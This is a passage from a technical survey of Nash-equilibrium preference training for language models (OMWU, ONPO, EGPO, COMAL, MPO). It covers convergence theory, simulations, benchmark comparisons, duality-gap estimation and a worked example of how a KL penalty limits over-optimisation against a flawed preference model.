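The bracket measures how far the current logits are from the equilibrium condition. Zhou and colleagues take an IPO loss, draw pairs uniformly from all possible responses, and measure win rates against the current policy. The gradient of this loss is 4/|Y| times the bracket, plus a constant that does not change any probability. One gradient step with learning rate ητ|Y|/4 therefore performs the update exactly. The second half works the same way, with win rates against π_half.

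One step is enough because the pairs are sampled uniformly. If they came from the current policy, the logits of responses that the policy rarely gives would have very small gradients and would need many steps to reach their targets.

Neither condition for exactness holds for language models. Almost all sequences drawn uniformly would be gibberish, so Zhou and colleagues sample from the current model at a high temperature, choosing among the ten most likely tokens at each position. The theory also assumes one adjustable parameter per response, which a neural network does not have.

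### Dropping the penalty

The look-ahead also works at τ = 0. The same calculation then gives, for any Nash equilibrium π★ of the preference game,

KL(π★‖π_next) ≤ KL(π★‖π_k) − (1 − η²/4)KL(π_half‖π_k)

With η below 2, the policy never moves away from any equilibrium, and it moves closer whenever the look-ahead policy differs from the current one. Plain mirror descent moves away from the equilibrium when preferences form a cycle.

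Optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU) makes the look-ahead cheaper. It measures win rates once per update and forecasts the next ones by assuming that their latest change will repeat:

π_next(y) ∝ π_k(y) · exp(η[2P(y ≻ π_k) − P(y ≻ π_prev)])

Here π_prev is the policy before π_k. The expression in brackets is the current win rate plus its change since the previous update.

The three-answer game, in which b beats a, c beats b and a beats c, shows what the forecast does. The differences between win rates take a simple form there:

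P(a ≻ π) − P(b ≻ π) = 1.1π(c) − 0.4

P(c ≻ π) − P(b ≻ π) = 0.4 − 1.1π(a)

Both are zero when a and c have their equilibrium shares of 4/11, or 36.4%. Suppose c is too common, at 42%, and the share of a has just risen from 35% to 36.4%. Answers b and c now win equally often, so mirror descent leaves the ratio between them unchanged while it raises a further. It starts to reduce c relative to b only after a passes its equilibrium share. OMWU projects the rise in a forward to 37.7%, where c's win rate is 1.5 percentage points below b's, so it starts to reduce c one update earlier.

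This small lead is enough to reverse the spiral. Near the equilibrium, the win rates push the policy sideways, and with η = 0.3 a sideways step of finite size ends about 0.2% further out. The forecast tilts the step inwards by about 0.4% of the distance, so the net movement is 0.2% inwards. Over a lap of about 100 updates, OMWU comes 18% closer to the equilibrium, while mirror descent moves about a fifth further away. With η = 1, OMWU halves the distance in a lap of about 29 updates. (These figures use a linear approximation around the equilibrium.)

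### ONPO

The first method to apply this idea to language models was Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO), from *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). ONPO keeps an auxiliary policy alongside the current one. In each iteration, the developer collects comparisons as in iterative IPO and minimises the same kind of loss on them twice. The first minimisation updates the auxiliary policy, and the second starts from the updated auxiliary policy and produces the next policy. If both minimisations are exact, the result is the OMWU update.

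The first version of the paper, from February 2025, proves a guarantee only for the average policy. After T iterations, that policy's duality gap is at most 4√D/T, where D is the largest divergence a policy can have from the initial one. The comparable bound for plain mirror descent is 4√D/√T.

The factor √D cannot be right for large D. Suppose everyone prefers one response to all others, and the initial policy gives it a probability of e^−D. With the theorem's step size of 1/2, the log-odds of this response rise by 1/4 per update, so the response takes 4D updates to become likely. After 8D updates, the average policy gives it a probability of only about half and has a gap of about 0.5, but the theorem's bound is 0.5/√D. Replacing √D with D fits the example and leaves the 1/T rate unchanged. The correction matters for language models, where D can be in the hundreds.

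The later conference version of *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* adds a theorem about the last iterate. If the Nash equilibrium is unique and η is at most 1/8, the divergence of the equilibrium from the current policy falls exponentially, which optimisation researchers call linear convergence. The proof relies on a 2020 theorem by Wei and colleagues about OMWU.

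Chen and colleagues nevertheless list ONPO as converging only on average, as do Zhou and colleagues. Both papers cite the first version of the ONPO paper, for which this was correct, but their entries are now out of date. Chen and colleagues also list ONPO and OMWU as separate methods with different rates, although the two have the same update when it is computed exactly. They differ in implementation, because Chen and colleagues' version of OMWU takes single gradient steps, as EGPO does, and has no inner loop.

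### How fast OMWU converges

Chen and colleagues analyse OMWU in the preference game without requiring a unique equilibrium. They assume that at least one equilibrium gives every response positive probability, which is implausible for text. Under this assumption, OMWU converges linearly after a burn-in period if η times the largest margin of victory in the preference table is below 1/2.

A burn-in is necessary because the policy can look balanced among the responses it uses even though a response it almost never gives would beat it. Suppose such a response has a probability of one in a million and wins 60% of comparisons against the policy. With η = 1, its log-odds rise by about 0.1 per update, so it stays rare and the policy changes little for about 140 updates.

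Two properties of the game determine the guaranteed speed. One is p, the smallest probability in the equilibrium to which training converges. The other is a matrix constant, C_P, which relates the size of the updates to the policy's distance from equilibrium. For each policy, the largest margin by which any response wins or loses against it is divided by the total difference between the policy's probabilities and those of its target equilibrium. C_P is the smallest value of this ratio. If C_P is small, a policy can be far from equilibrium while all responses do almost equally well against it, so the updates are tiny.

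The bound on the burn-in grows as 1/(p⁶C_P⁴), and afterwards the divergence falls at a rate proportional to η²p³C_P². Halving p makes the guaranteed burn-in 64 times longer and the later convergence eight times slower. This rate is still a large improvement on the one from Wei and colleagues, which contains the factor exp(−3 log |Y|/p). For ten equally likely responses, that factor is about 10⁻³⁰, while p³ is 10⁻³.

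Chen and colleagues do not believe either of their bounds is tight. In the three-answer game, p is 3/11 and C_P is 0.275, so with η = 1 the expression for the rate is about 0.0015, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The linear approximation gives 0.047. With 100 responses, p is at most 0.01, so 1/p⁶ alone is at least a trillion.

In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) prove linear convergence for a wider class of games with any number of players. The class includes every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all options. Their theorem covers both OMWU and extragradient updates. It doesn't require a unique equilibrium and has no separate burn-in, although its constants also depend on the game. They also prove that, for a class that includes two-player games, the version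 without a forecast moves away from equilibrium at a geometric rate.

Neither of these theorems applies to the simple two-answer example, because both assume full support and the example's only equilibrium never gives the worse answer. ONPO's last-iterate theorem applies because it assumes a unique equilibrium instead. Almost every preference table has a unique equilibrium, so this older assumption fits realistic preferences better, although it leads to worse constants.

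The table compares the guarantees, leaving out logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the game.

| Method | Penalty | Updates to reach a gap of ε | Policy covered | Inner loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | none | 1/ε² | average | yes |
| MPO | moving reference | 1/ε² in Chen and colleagues; no finite bound in Zhou and colleagues | last | yes |
| ONPO, first version | none | 1/ε | average | yes |
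| ONPO, conference version | none | log(1/ε), if the equilibrium is unique | last | yes |
| EGPO | fixed reference, τ proportional to ε | 1/ε | last | no |
| OMWU | none | log(1/ε) after burn-in, if an equilibrium uses every response | last | no |

### Simulations with 10 and 100 responses

Chen and colleagues tested these methods and mirror descent on two sets of randomly generated preference tables, one with 10 responses and a separate parameter for each, and the other with 100 responses and a small neural network as the policy. The penalised methods used τ = 0.001.

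With 10 responses, OMWU's duality gap fell exponentially on every table. With 100 responses and a network, OMWU still did better than the other methods. The penalised methods' duality gaps stopped shrinking at a level set by τ, as the theory predicts, but that level was low. If their reference was uniform, the bias in the gap was at most 0.005 for 10 responses and 0.009 for 100, so the best rival could win at most 50.5% of the time.

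SPPO, MPO and ONPO did not converge, even after an extensive search for good settings. Chen and colleagues suggest that 10 inner gradient steps per update were too few, but these methods already took three to ten times as long to run as the others. With exact minimisation, ONPO would have followed the same path as OMWU, so its failure suggests that the inner loop was the cause rather than the choice of game.

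Chen and colleagues built each table by drawing a number of random policies and making all of them equilibria. Random policies give every response positive probability, so these tables met the theorem's main assumption by design, which gave OMWU one advantage. The exceptions were tables built without any random policies. The researchers did not fine-tune a language model, citing limited resources.

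### Games in which OMWU is slow

The constants in these theorems allow arbitrarily slow convergence, and better proofs cannot entirely remove the problem. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any small δ there is a zero-sum game with two options per player in which OMWU still has a large duality gap after 1/δ updates. So no bound that depends only on the numbers of options and updates can guarantee convergence.

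In their example, one player's equilibrium gives its second option a probability of only about δ. Early in training, the first option does better, and the log-odds in its favour build up over many updates. When the second option becomes the better one, later updates have to undo this build-up before the player's behaviour changes. Meanwhile, the opponent keeps adjusting and goes far past its own equilibrium policy. The two policies eventually converge, but through many slowly shrinking loops.

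The two players have different payoffs in this game, so it is not a preference game. A preference game with four responses can reproduce it exactly, however. Let A(i, j) be what the first player pays the second when they choose options i and j, and let each response be a pair (i, j), with one option for each role. Then set

P((i, j) ≻ (i′, j′)) = 1/2 + [A(i′, j) − A(i, j′)]/2

From a uniform start, OMWU in this preference game follows the same path as in the original game at half the step size, with the same duality gap. The construction is new here, but it adapts a standard way of making games symmetric. One equilibrium of the preference game gives all four responses positive probability, the smallest being about δ/2, so the theorem of Chen and colleagues applies. Their burn-in must therefore grow at least in proportion to 1/p in games like this one.

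Cai and colleagues attribute the slowness to OMWU's log-probabilities being running totals, in which an old win rate counts as much as a recent one. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA) is a similar method that updates the probabilities directly. Once a probability reaches zero it cannot fall further, so there is less to undo later. OGDA has a last-iterate guarantee of order 1/√T that depends only on the number of options and the size of the payoffs. Chen and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both rule it out for language models because each update requires projecting onto the set of probability distributions, which is not feasible for a network.

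A KL penalty also steadily reduces the influence of old win rates. In EGPO's update, the exponent 1 − ητ gives a win rate from k updates ago a weight of (1 − ητ)^k. This is why EGPO's guarantee contains no constant like p or C_P. In the four-response game, with η = 1, EGPO reaches a duality gap of 0.01 within about 6,400 updates for any δ. If δ is far below 1/6,400, OMWU still has a large gap at that point. On most games OMWU will eventually be more accurate, because its error keeps falling while EGPO's stops falling at the bias.

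### Learning from sampled comparisons

The convergence rates so far assume that each update uses exact win rates. In practice, a developer estimates win rates from a limited number of comparisons, and convergence can then be much harder to achieve for the last iterate than for the average of the iterates.

The obstacle is greatest when each player sees only its own payoff. Fiegel and colleagues show in *The Harder Path* (2026) that the average policy can then reach a duality gap of order t^(−1/2) after t rounds, but the last iterate cannot do better than about t^(−1/4) under their stricter measures of convergence. Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds for the average and 100 million for the last iterate. The last iterate is slower because an equilibrium policy can make all the opponent's options equally good. As one player approaches such a policy, the differences between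 the opponent's options shrink, and the opponent needs more samples to tell them apart.

Preference training gives the developer more information, because the developer sees both responses in every comparison. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is enough to restore the t^(−1/2) rate for the last iterate, with high probability. The algorithm estimates every entry of the payoff table, solves a penalised version of the estimated game, and plays the solution while it collects data for the next estimate. Each period of play is twice as long as the one before.

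The penalty in this algorithm is a log barrier, γ Σ log(1/π(y)), whose weight γ falls roughly as 1/√t. Up to a factor and a constant, it equals KL(uniform‖π), which is a KL penalty with the two policies in the opposite order. It grows without limit as any response's probability approaches zero, so the policy keeps trying every response. The bias it introduces disappears as γ shrinks. The penalty is there to make the policy collect information, which would be necessary even if exact updates converged without a penalty.

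An example from Hait and colleagues shows why a developer cannot just stop sampling bad responses. Suppose response 1 always beats response 2, responses 1 and 3 tie, and response 2 beats response 3 by a tiny unknown margin. Response 1 is then the only one that loses to neither of the others. The developer can learn that response 3 loses to another response only by comparing it with response 2, which looks like the worst of the three.

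The number of comparisons needed still depends on the number of responses, d. Hait and colleagues' bound on the gap after t comparisons is of order d²/√t. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) improves this to √(d/t), up to logarithmic factors, and shows that no algorithm can do better in general. Reaching a gap of ε therefore takes about d/ε² comparisons in the worst case, or a million for 100 responses and a gap of 0.01. The games in the lower-bound proof are not preference games, but the same reasoning applies if one response is slightly better than all the others, since the developer has to test every response to find the best one.

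No developer can make d/ε² comparisons when d is the number of possible texts. Preference training must therefore rely on the network to generalise from the responses it samples to similar ones, which none of these theorems covers. Zhang's algorithm also plays a running average of auxiliary policies, which a single network cannot easily represent.

Sampling also limits what a weaker penalty can achieve. With exact win rates, OMWU raises the probability of any response that keeps beating the current policy, however rare it is at first. If the developer only compares responses sampled from the current policy, a response with a probability of e^−300 will in practice never appear, so the data can favour it only through similar responses that do appear. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) makes this point about online DPO, which trains on comparisons between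 the current policy's own samples. When the penalty is small, this method may take exponentially many rounds to find a good response that is rare under the reference policy. Even after the developer removes the penalty, training can therefore fail to find a good response because the starting model rarely produces it.

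## What do experiments with language models show?

In experiments with language models, methods that move or drop the fixed reference have mostly beaten methods that keep it. A smaller regularisation bias may not be the reason, because the methods also differ in how far they train the model, how stable the training is and how they implement each update. None of COMAL, MPO, ONPO and EGPO measured the duality gap of a language model, so nobody knows how close the trained models are to a Nash equilibrium.

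### COMAL's win rates

Liu and colleagues used COMAL to fine-tune Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through extensive post-training, and Qwen2.5-7B, which they first trained on example answers. They took the prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, and each run lasted three rounds of six iterations.

In place of human judges, a preference oracle averaged the win probabilities of two Bradley-Terry reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. For the test, the trained models answered the 805 prompts in the AlpacaEval benchmark, and the same oracle judged the answers. This is a sensible way to test whether training solves the game that the oracle defines, but it provides no evidence about people's preferences.

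The table gives the share of comparisons that COMAL won.

| Opponent | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| IPO, one pass over the prompts | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| DPO, one pass over the prompts | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| INPO, 1/η = 0.002 | 64.2% | 57.9% |
| Iterative IPO, 1/η = 0.002 | 60.2% | 56.9% |
| INPO, 1/η = 0.1 | 86.1% | not run |
| Iterative IPO, 1/η = 0.1 | 63.0% | not run |

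These percentages are consistent with one win-or-loss verdict on each of 805 prompts (64.2% is 517 out of 805), which gives a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. COMAL's leads are all larger than that, but the tables include only one trained model for each method and setting, so the margin does not account for differences between training runs.

On Llama, INPO and iterative IPO with 1/η = 0.002 collapsed after iteration 6, so Liu and colleagues compared COMAL's final model with their iteration-6 checkpoints. Raising 1/η to 0.1 kept these methods stable to the end but limited their improvement. On Qwen, the comparison uses the best checkpoint of each competing method.

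The next table shows the results on standard benchmarks. The first four test mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and coding. In the last two, GPT-4 compares the model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, starting model | 77.0 | 63.5 | 66.4 | 79.2 | 25.0 | 21.3 |
| Llama, iterative IPO | 71.5 | 64.4 | 62.6 | 77.7 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
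| Llama, INPO | 73.0 | 64.7 | 61.7 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 41.0 |
| Llama, COMAL | 77.5 | 64.9 | 63.3 | 77.2 | 53.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen, starting model | 77.5 | 70.9 | 65.6 | 84.0 | 14.7 | 22.3 |
| Qwen, iterative IPO | 91.0 | 70.8 | 71.9 | 86.3 | 42.9 | 64.5 |
| Qwen, INPO | 91.5 | 70.7 | 71.0 | 86.8 | 39.8 | 62.2 |
| Qwen, COMAL | 91.0 | 70.8 | 72.3 | 85.1 | 42.2 | 63.0 |

Moving the reference did not cause a large loss of general ability. A single pass of IPO or DPO caused a larger loss on Llama, where the reasoning score fell from 66.4 to 53.4 with IPO and to 51.0 with DPO.

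Iterative IPO leads on Arena-Hard with both models, and on AlpacaEval with Qwen. Liu and colleagues reply that they used iterative IPO's best checkpoint but COMAL's last one, and that a contest against one fixed baseline does not match COMAL's objective. The second point is right, because an equilibrium policy need not be the policy that beats a particular opponent most often. The differences are also small. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so a lead of 1.5 or 2.5 points could easily be chance.

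### An oracle without cycles

Liu and colleagues mixed two reward models to simulate disagreement among annotators, but the mixture's majority preferences cannot form a cycle. (The proof is new here.) Let u and v be the differences between the scores of y and y′ under the two reward models. The oracle's probability that y wins is

P(y ≻ y′) = ½σ(u) + ½σ(v)

This is above 1/2 exactly when σ(u) > 1 − σ(v) = σ(−v). Since σ is increasing, this means u > −v, or u + v > 0. The oracle therefore always favours the response with the higher combined score, so its preferences cannot form a cycle.

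For each prompt, the response with the highest combined score beats every other response, so mirror descent with small steps converges to it. Large steps do not create a cycle either, because the best reply to any single response has a higher combined score than that response, unless that response already has the highest score.

So COMAL's lead over iterative IPO in these tests cannot come from escaping a preference cycle, which is the main theoretical reason for preferring COMAL. A cycle cannot explain the collapse on Llama either. Liu and colleagues suspect that a model with so much earlier post-training is harder to update.

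The regularisation bias does not depend on cycles, so it could still explain some of the lead over INPO. But in a game like this one, a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model would also bring the policy closer to the equilibrium.

In an additional test in the appendix, the oracle was a preference model that reads both responses together, so its preferences could contain cycles. Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, for up to 42 iterations. COMAL's best checkpoint won 51.3% of comparisons against the best INPO checkpoint with 1/η = 0.002, which is within the margin of error of an even split, and 55.9% against the best iterative IPO checkpoint. With the last checkpoints, COMAL won 56.8% against the same INPO setting, mostly because it was more stable. INPO had started to get worse after five passes over the prompts, while COMAL kept improving into the sixth.

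### What made COMAL better?

On Llama, COMAL's first six iterations use the same procedure and settings as the INPO model it later beats, so the 64.2% win rate measures what COMAL gained from 12 more iterations. COMAL's reference and its 1/η both changed after iteration 6, and either change could have prevented the collapse.

The experiments lack a control that runs iterative IPO on COMAL's schedule for 1/η, six iterations at 0.002 followed by 12 at 0.1. The competing methods trained with 1/η = 0.1 do not replace this control, because they used that value from the start.

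The INPO and iterative IPO models trained with 1/η = 0.1 give the clearest evidence that a fixed reference can limit a model's improvement. Both were trained for 18 iterations, but only INPO kept a penalty towards the starting model, with τ at about 0.033. The model from a single pass of IPO won 83% of comparisons against the INPO model but only 28% against the iterative IPO model.

This large difference may still reflect how far each method can move the policy. In the two-answer game, with exact updates at these settings, INPO can raise the log-odds of the better answer by at most 30δ, while iterative IPO raises them by 180δ in 18 iterations. INPO could also reach 180δ with a fixed reference if τ were a sixth as large.

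On Qwen, 1/η stayed at 0.002 throughout, so a change in step size cannot explain the 57.9% win rate against INPO. The effect of the moving reference is still confounded with the amount of training. By the same calculation, 18 exact iterations raise the log-odds by about 1,500δ with INPO, 4,100δ with COMAL and 9,000δ with iterative IPO. Actual training takes much smaller steps than exact updates, but the three methods may well rank in the same order.

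Liu and colleagues answer that COMAL's improvement does not come solely from a looser constraint, since iterative IPO is constrained even less and still does worse. This shows that less constraint is not always better, but the best level could still lie between those of INPO and iterative IPO, as COMAL's does. Their search for good settings could not test this possibility, because they kept ητ at 1/3 and so never combined INPO's step size with a weaker penalty.

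### MPO's safety tests

Wang and colleagues tested MPO on Gemma-2B, a small model from Google. They first trained it on example answers, then ran three rounds of self-play on prompts from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-Harmless. A cost model not used in training scored the answers, giving safer ones lower scores.

| Model | Cost, PKU-SafeRLHF | Cost, HH-Harmless | GPT-4o: win / tie / loss |
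|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 | – |
| Round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8% / 26.5% / 21.7% |
| Round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 69.9% / 19.3% / 10.8% |
| Round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5% / 10.9% / 9.6% |
| No self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1% / 54.2% / 15.7% |

The last column shows how GPT-4o judged comparisons with the starting model. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rates for the three rounds are about 65%, 80% and 85%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 questions, so the 79.5% figure has a margin of error of about nine points.

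These gains show that training worked by the standards of both judges, but beating the starting model is weak evidence that a model is near an equilibrium. In the COMAL experiment on Llama, a single pass of IPO beat the starting model 93% of the time, slightly more often than COMAL did, but lost 78% of its comparisons with COMAL.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version of MPO with a fixed reference, and it did clearly worse. They take this as confirmation that a fixed reference leads only to the regularised equilibrium. The same result would be expected if the penalty just kept the model closer to its starting point. A run with a fixed reference and a weaker penalty could distinguish the two explanations, but the ablation did not include one.

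The run without self-play also suggests this limit. It used as many prompts as all three rounds combined, but did little better than round 1 on one dataset and worse on the other. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model overfitted to its opponent. If both the opponent and the reference stayed fixed, the model may also have stopped improving because it had reached the best reply that the penalty allowed.

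In a second experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B for four rounds on 30,000 general prompts. Its average on six difficult academic benchmarks rose only from 33.2 to 34.0. On another benchmark, MixEval-Hard, the model scored higher than models trained with iterative DPO and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Neither method is a version of MPO with a fixed reference, so the comparison provides little evidence about the bias.

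### Same target, different results

Implementation can matter as much as the choice of equilibrium. Wang and colleagues tried a variant of MPO that subtracts the KL penalty from the reward instead of adding it to the training loss, which is equivalent in theory. After three rounds, the variant's cost on PKU-SafeRLHF was −4.81, compared with −11.38 for the main version. The coefficients also differed (0.02 and 0.2), so the form of the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

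Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested EGPO. They fine-tuned one copy of Google's gemma-2-2b-it as a preference model and treated its judgements as the true preferences. They trained a separate copy with each method for ten epochs on PKU-SafeRLHF, then selected the two checkpoints per method that did best against the reference policy. The preference model also judged the final comparisons.

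Two of the baselines were implementations of Nash-MD. The one that used gradients of an IPO loss won 70% to 71% of comparisons against the other, a policy-gradient version from a standard software library. That lead is larger than COMAL's over INPO or iterative IPO at their better settings, although both versions of Nash-MD have the same target.

EGPO itself won about 77% of comparisons against the reference, while no rival won more than 73%. In direct comparisons it won 56% to 58% against mirror descent on the regularised game, 53% to 56% against the better version of Nash-MD, and 51% to 53% against MPO. (The ranges cover the four pairings of selected checkpoints.)

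The comparison with MPO is especially relevant because it comes from an independent run of that method, using its developers' code with small changes. EGPO, which keeps a fixed reference, had a slightly higher unpenalised win rate than MPO, which moves the reference to remove the bias. The margin is narrow, and selecting checkpoints by their results against the reference may have helped some methods more than others, but moving the reference did not give MPO an advantage here.

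Zhou and colleagues also report non-transitive behaviour in their preference model, based on MPO beating Nash-MD directly but having a lower win rate against the reference. Both methods beat the reference, so the three can be ranked MPO, Nash-MD, reference, and there is no cycle. Even a cycle between policies would not prove that preferences between responses are cyclic. Similarly, three dice can form a cycle in which each usually rolls higher than the next, even though the numbers on them are ordered.

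### ONPO's benchmark scores

Zhang and colleagues tested ONPO, which has no penalty for moving away from a fixed reference, on models based on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. A pairwise preference model supplied the training comparisons. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against those of a fixed baseline model on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

| Method | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Llama, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama, Arena-Hard |
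|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 32.0 | 22.2 | 28.3 | 31.9 |
| SPPO | 33.1 | 24.5 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| INPO | 35.3 | 25.3 | 44.2 | 37.0 |
| ONPO | 42.8 | 29.7 | 48.6 | 36.4 |

ONPO leads in three of the four columns, by 4.4 to 7.5 points, and INPO is slightly ahead in the fourth. Zhang and colleagues write that the results align with their better bound on the duality gap. But the scores are win rates against one opponent, scored by a different judge from the one used in training, so a higher score does not imply a smaller duality gap. The experiments on Mistral also used step sizes from about 67 to 200, far above the last-iterate theorem's limit of 1/8.

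ONPO may also have an advantage because it runs a second minimisation on each batch, which moves the policy further using the same data. In the two-answer game, three batches with exact updates raise the log-odds of the better answer by 4ηδ with ONPO, 3ηδ with iterative IPO and about 2.1ηδ with INPO (for ητ = 1/3). At equal step sizes, ONPO would therefore move the policy almost twice as far as INPO, even when the preferences contain no cycle for its forecast to correct.

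### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A more informative experiment would start from one model and give every run the same prompts, preference model, step size and number of iterations. It would need at least four runs:

- INPO with a fixed reference and penalty strength τ
- INPO with a fixed reference and penalty strength τ/3
- COMAL with penalty strength τ and three rounds
- iterative IPO

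If COMAL beat the first run but only tied with the second, the likely explanation would be the weaker overall constraint. If it also beat the second, moving the reference would itself seem to help. The researchers should record each policy's KL divergence from the original model during training and compare policies at equal divergence, since equal settings do not guarantee equal amounts of training. They should also repeat every run with several random seeds. If the step size has to change during a run, as it did on Llama, it should change at the same point in all the runs.

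Repeating the experiment with a second oracle would test the role of preference cycles. An equal mixture of two Bradley-Terry models cannot produce cycles, but a mixture of three can. The researchers would have to check that cycles occur among responses the language models produce. If COMAL's lead over iterative IPO were equally large with both oracles, cycles could not be the main cause of that lead.

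### Estimating a language model's duality gap

Every head-to-head win gives a lower bound on the loser's duality gap. If the shares in the COMAL tables are taken as win rates, INPO's gap is at least 0.28 on Llama and 0.16 on Qwen. The bounds for iterative IPO are about 0.20 and 0.14. No rival in the tables beat COMAL, so the results show only that its gap is at least zero, which is true of every policy. None of those rivals had been trained specifically to beat COMAL.

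Researchers could train such a rival by freezing COMAL's policy and using ordinary reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty, to maximise the probability that the rival's answer beats a sample from that policy. A rival that won 60% of comparisons on new prompts would show that the gap is at least 0.2. If training found no successful rival, the policy might be close to equilibrium or the search might have been too weak. To check the search, researchers could repeat it with the same amount of training against a policy with a known weakness.

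Another method takes less compute and needs no further training. For each prompt, researchers could collect 64 candidate answers, estimate how often each one beats eight samples from the policy, and keep the one with the highest estimate. They would then test it against eight new samples, because the highest of 64 noisy estimates is usually too high. On the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, each of COMAL's two reward models would score 64,400 answers.

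With COMAL's oracle, even two candidates may be enough to expose a gap. Suppose the judge always picks the answer with the higher win probability under the oracle, and no two of COMAL's answers to a prompt have the same combined score. The better of two COMAL answers then beats a third with probability 2/3, because each of the three is equally likely to have the highest score. That is higher than COMAL's 60.2% win rate against iterative IPO. If the judge uses the oracle's probabilities instead, the advantage is smaller and depends on how much the scores differ.

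All these methods give only lower bounds. An upper bound would have to cover every possible answer to every prompt, including answers that no available model is likely to produce. These methods can therefore disprove a claimed 50% guarantee for a language model but not confirm one.

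## When is the regularised equilibrium the better target?

The regularised equilibrium is the better target when the preference model overrates responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The duality gap is computed from the preference model, so a policy can have a gap of zero and still give answers that people dislike. Keeping the policy away from such answers lowers its win rate under the preference model but raises its win rate with people. This argument is separate from the one about convergence.

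### Two reasons to stay close

Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The first is that the preference model may be more accurate on responses like those of the reference policy, for example because that policy generated the responses in its training data. When data is limited, the model's accuracy on a pair depends on how many similar comparisons it was trained on. Only with unlimited data and a flexible enough network would it learn the right probability for every pair, whichever policy generated the responses. The second reason is that a developer may need to keep the new policy close to one already known to be safe.

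These reasons can call for different reference policies. If the developer keeps collecting human comparisons between the latest policy's responses and updates the preference model with them, the region where the preference model is accurate moves with the policy, and the reference should move too. If the penalty is meant to keep the policy close to a model known to be safe, the reference should stay fixed. If the developer uses an off-the-shelf preference model trained on other models' responses, closeness to the reference may be a poor guide to the preference model's accuracy.

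The safety argument also needs a fairly large τ. Under the formula for π_τ, the probability of any response, or any group of responses, can grow by a factor of at most exp(1/τ). If the safe model gives a harmful answer once in a million responses, a policy with τ = 0.1 gives one at most 2.2% of the time, whatever the preference model's outputs. At τ = 0.05 the limit is above 100%, so it provides no guarantee, and experiments with language models use far smaller values.

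### One misrated answer

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: an ordinary one, a good one and an odd one. The reference policy gives the good answer 10% of the time, the odd one 0.01% of the time and the ordinary one otherwise. Each answer has a quality, and one answer beats another with probability 1/2 plus the difference in quality. The preference model assigns qualities of 0 to the ordinary answer, 0.1 to the good one and 0.2 to the odd one. The first two are correct, but people would rate the odd answer at −0.3. The preference model therefore predicts that the odd answer beats the good one 60% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

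In this game the difference between two answers' win rates is the same against every opponent, so the regularised equilibrium is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(q(y)/τ), where q is the quality according to the preference model. The last two columns of the table give the win rate against the best rival, first by the preference model's verdicts and then by people's. (The example and its figures are new.)

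| Policy | Ordinary | Good | Odd | Worst case, preference model | Worst case, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.01% | 31.0% | 41.0% |
| π_τ, τ = 0.1 | 76.8% | 23.2% | 0.06% | 32.3% | 42.3% |
| π_τ, τ = 0.05 | 54.7% | 44.9% | 0.3% | 34.6% | 44.4% |
| π_τ, τ = 0.027 | 17.6% | 79.2% | 3.2% | 38.6% | 47.0% |
| π_τ, τ = 0.02 | 5.0% | 82.7% | 12.3% | 40.7% | 44.6% |
| π_τ, τ = 0.01 | 0.0% | 4.3% | 95.7% | 49.6% | 11.7% |
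| Unregularised equilibrium | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 10.0% |

π_τ does better than the unregularised equilibrium by people's preferences at every positive τ, though only slightly at 0.01. It does better than the untrained reference only when τ is above about 0.018, and it does best at about 0.027. The preference model's column keeps rising as τ falls, so a developer who watches only that column would miss the decline in real quality. Researchers call this over-optimisation, which means that training keeps improving the learned rating after quality has begun to fall.

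The odd answer is rated 0.1 higher than the good one but is a thousand times rarer under the reference, so it becomes the more common of the two in the regularised equilibrium only when τ drops below 0.1/log 1000, or about 0.014. If the two were equally common under the reference, the odd answer would be more common in the equilibrium at every τ. The penalty therefore does little about errors that affect common responses, such as a preference model's inflated ratings for a style that the reference already uses often.

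The penalty also has the same effect whether an answer is overrated or excellent. If the preference model were right about the odd answer, people's preferences would match the model's column, and the policy with τ = 0.027 would lose 11 percentage points to the best rival. The unregularised equilibrium loses nothing in that case and 40 points if the model is wrong. On average, the unregularised equilibrium does better if the model's high rating is right more than about 76% of the time.

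The example depends on the errors being uneven. If the preference model were off by at most ε on every pair, people would prefer any rival to its unregularised equilibrium at most 1/2 + ε of the time, because no rival wins more than half the time under the model. There is therefore reason for a penalty when the model is accurate near the reference and badly wrong elsewhere, but not when it is only slightly wrong everywhere.

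### Adding penalties to self-play

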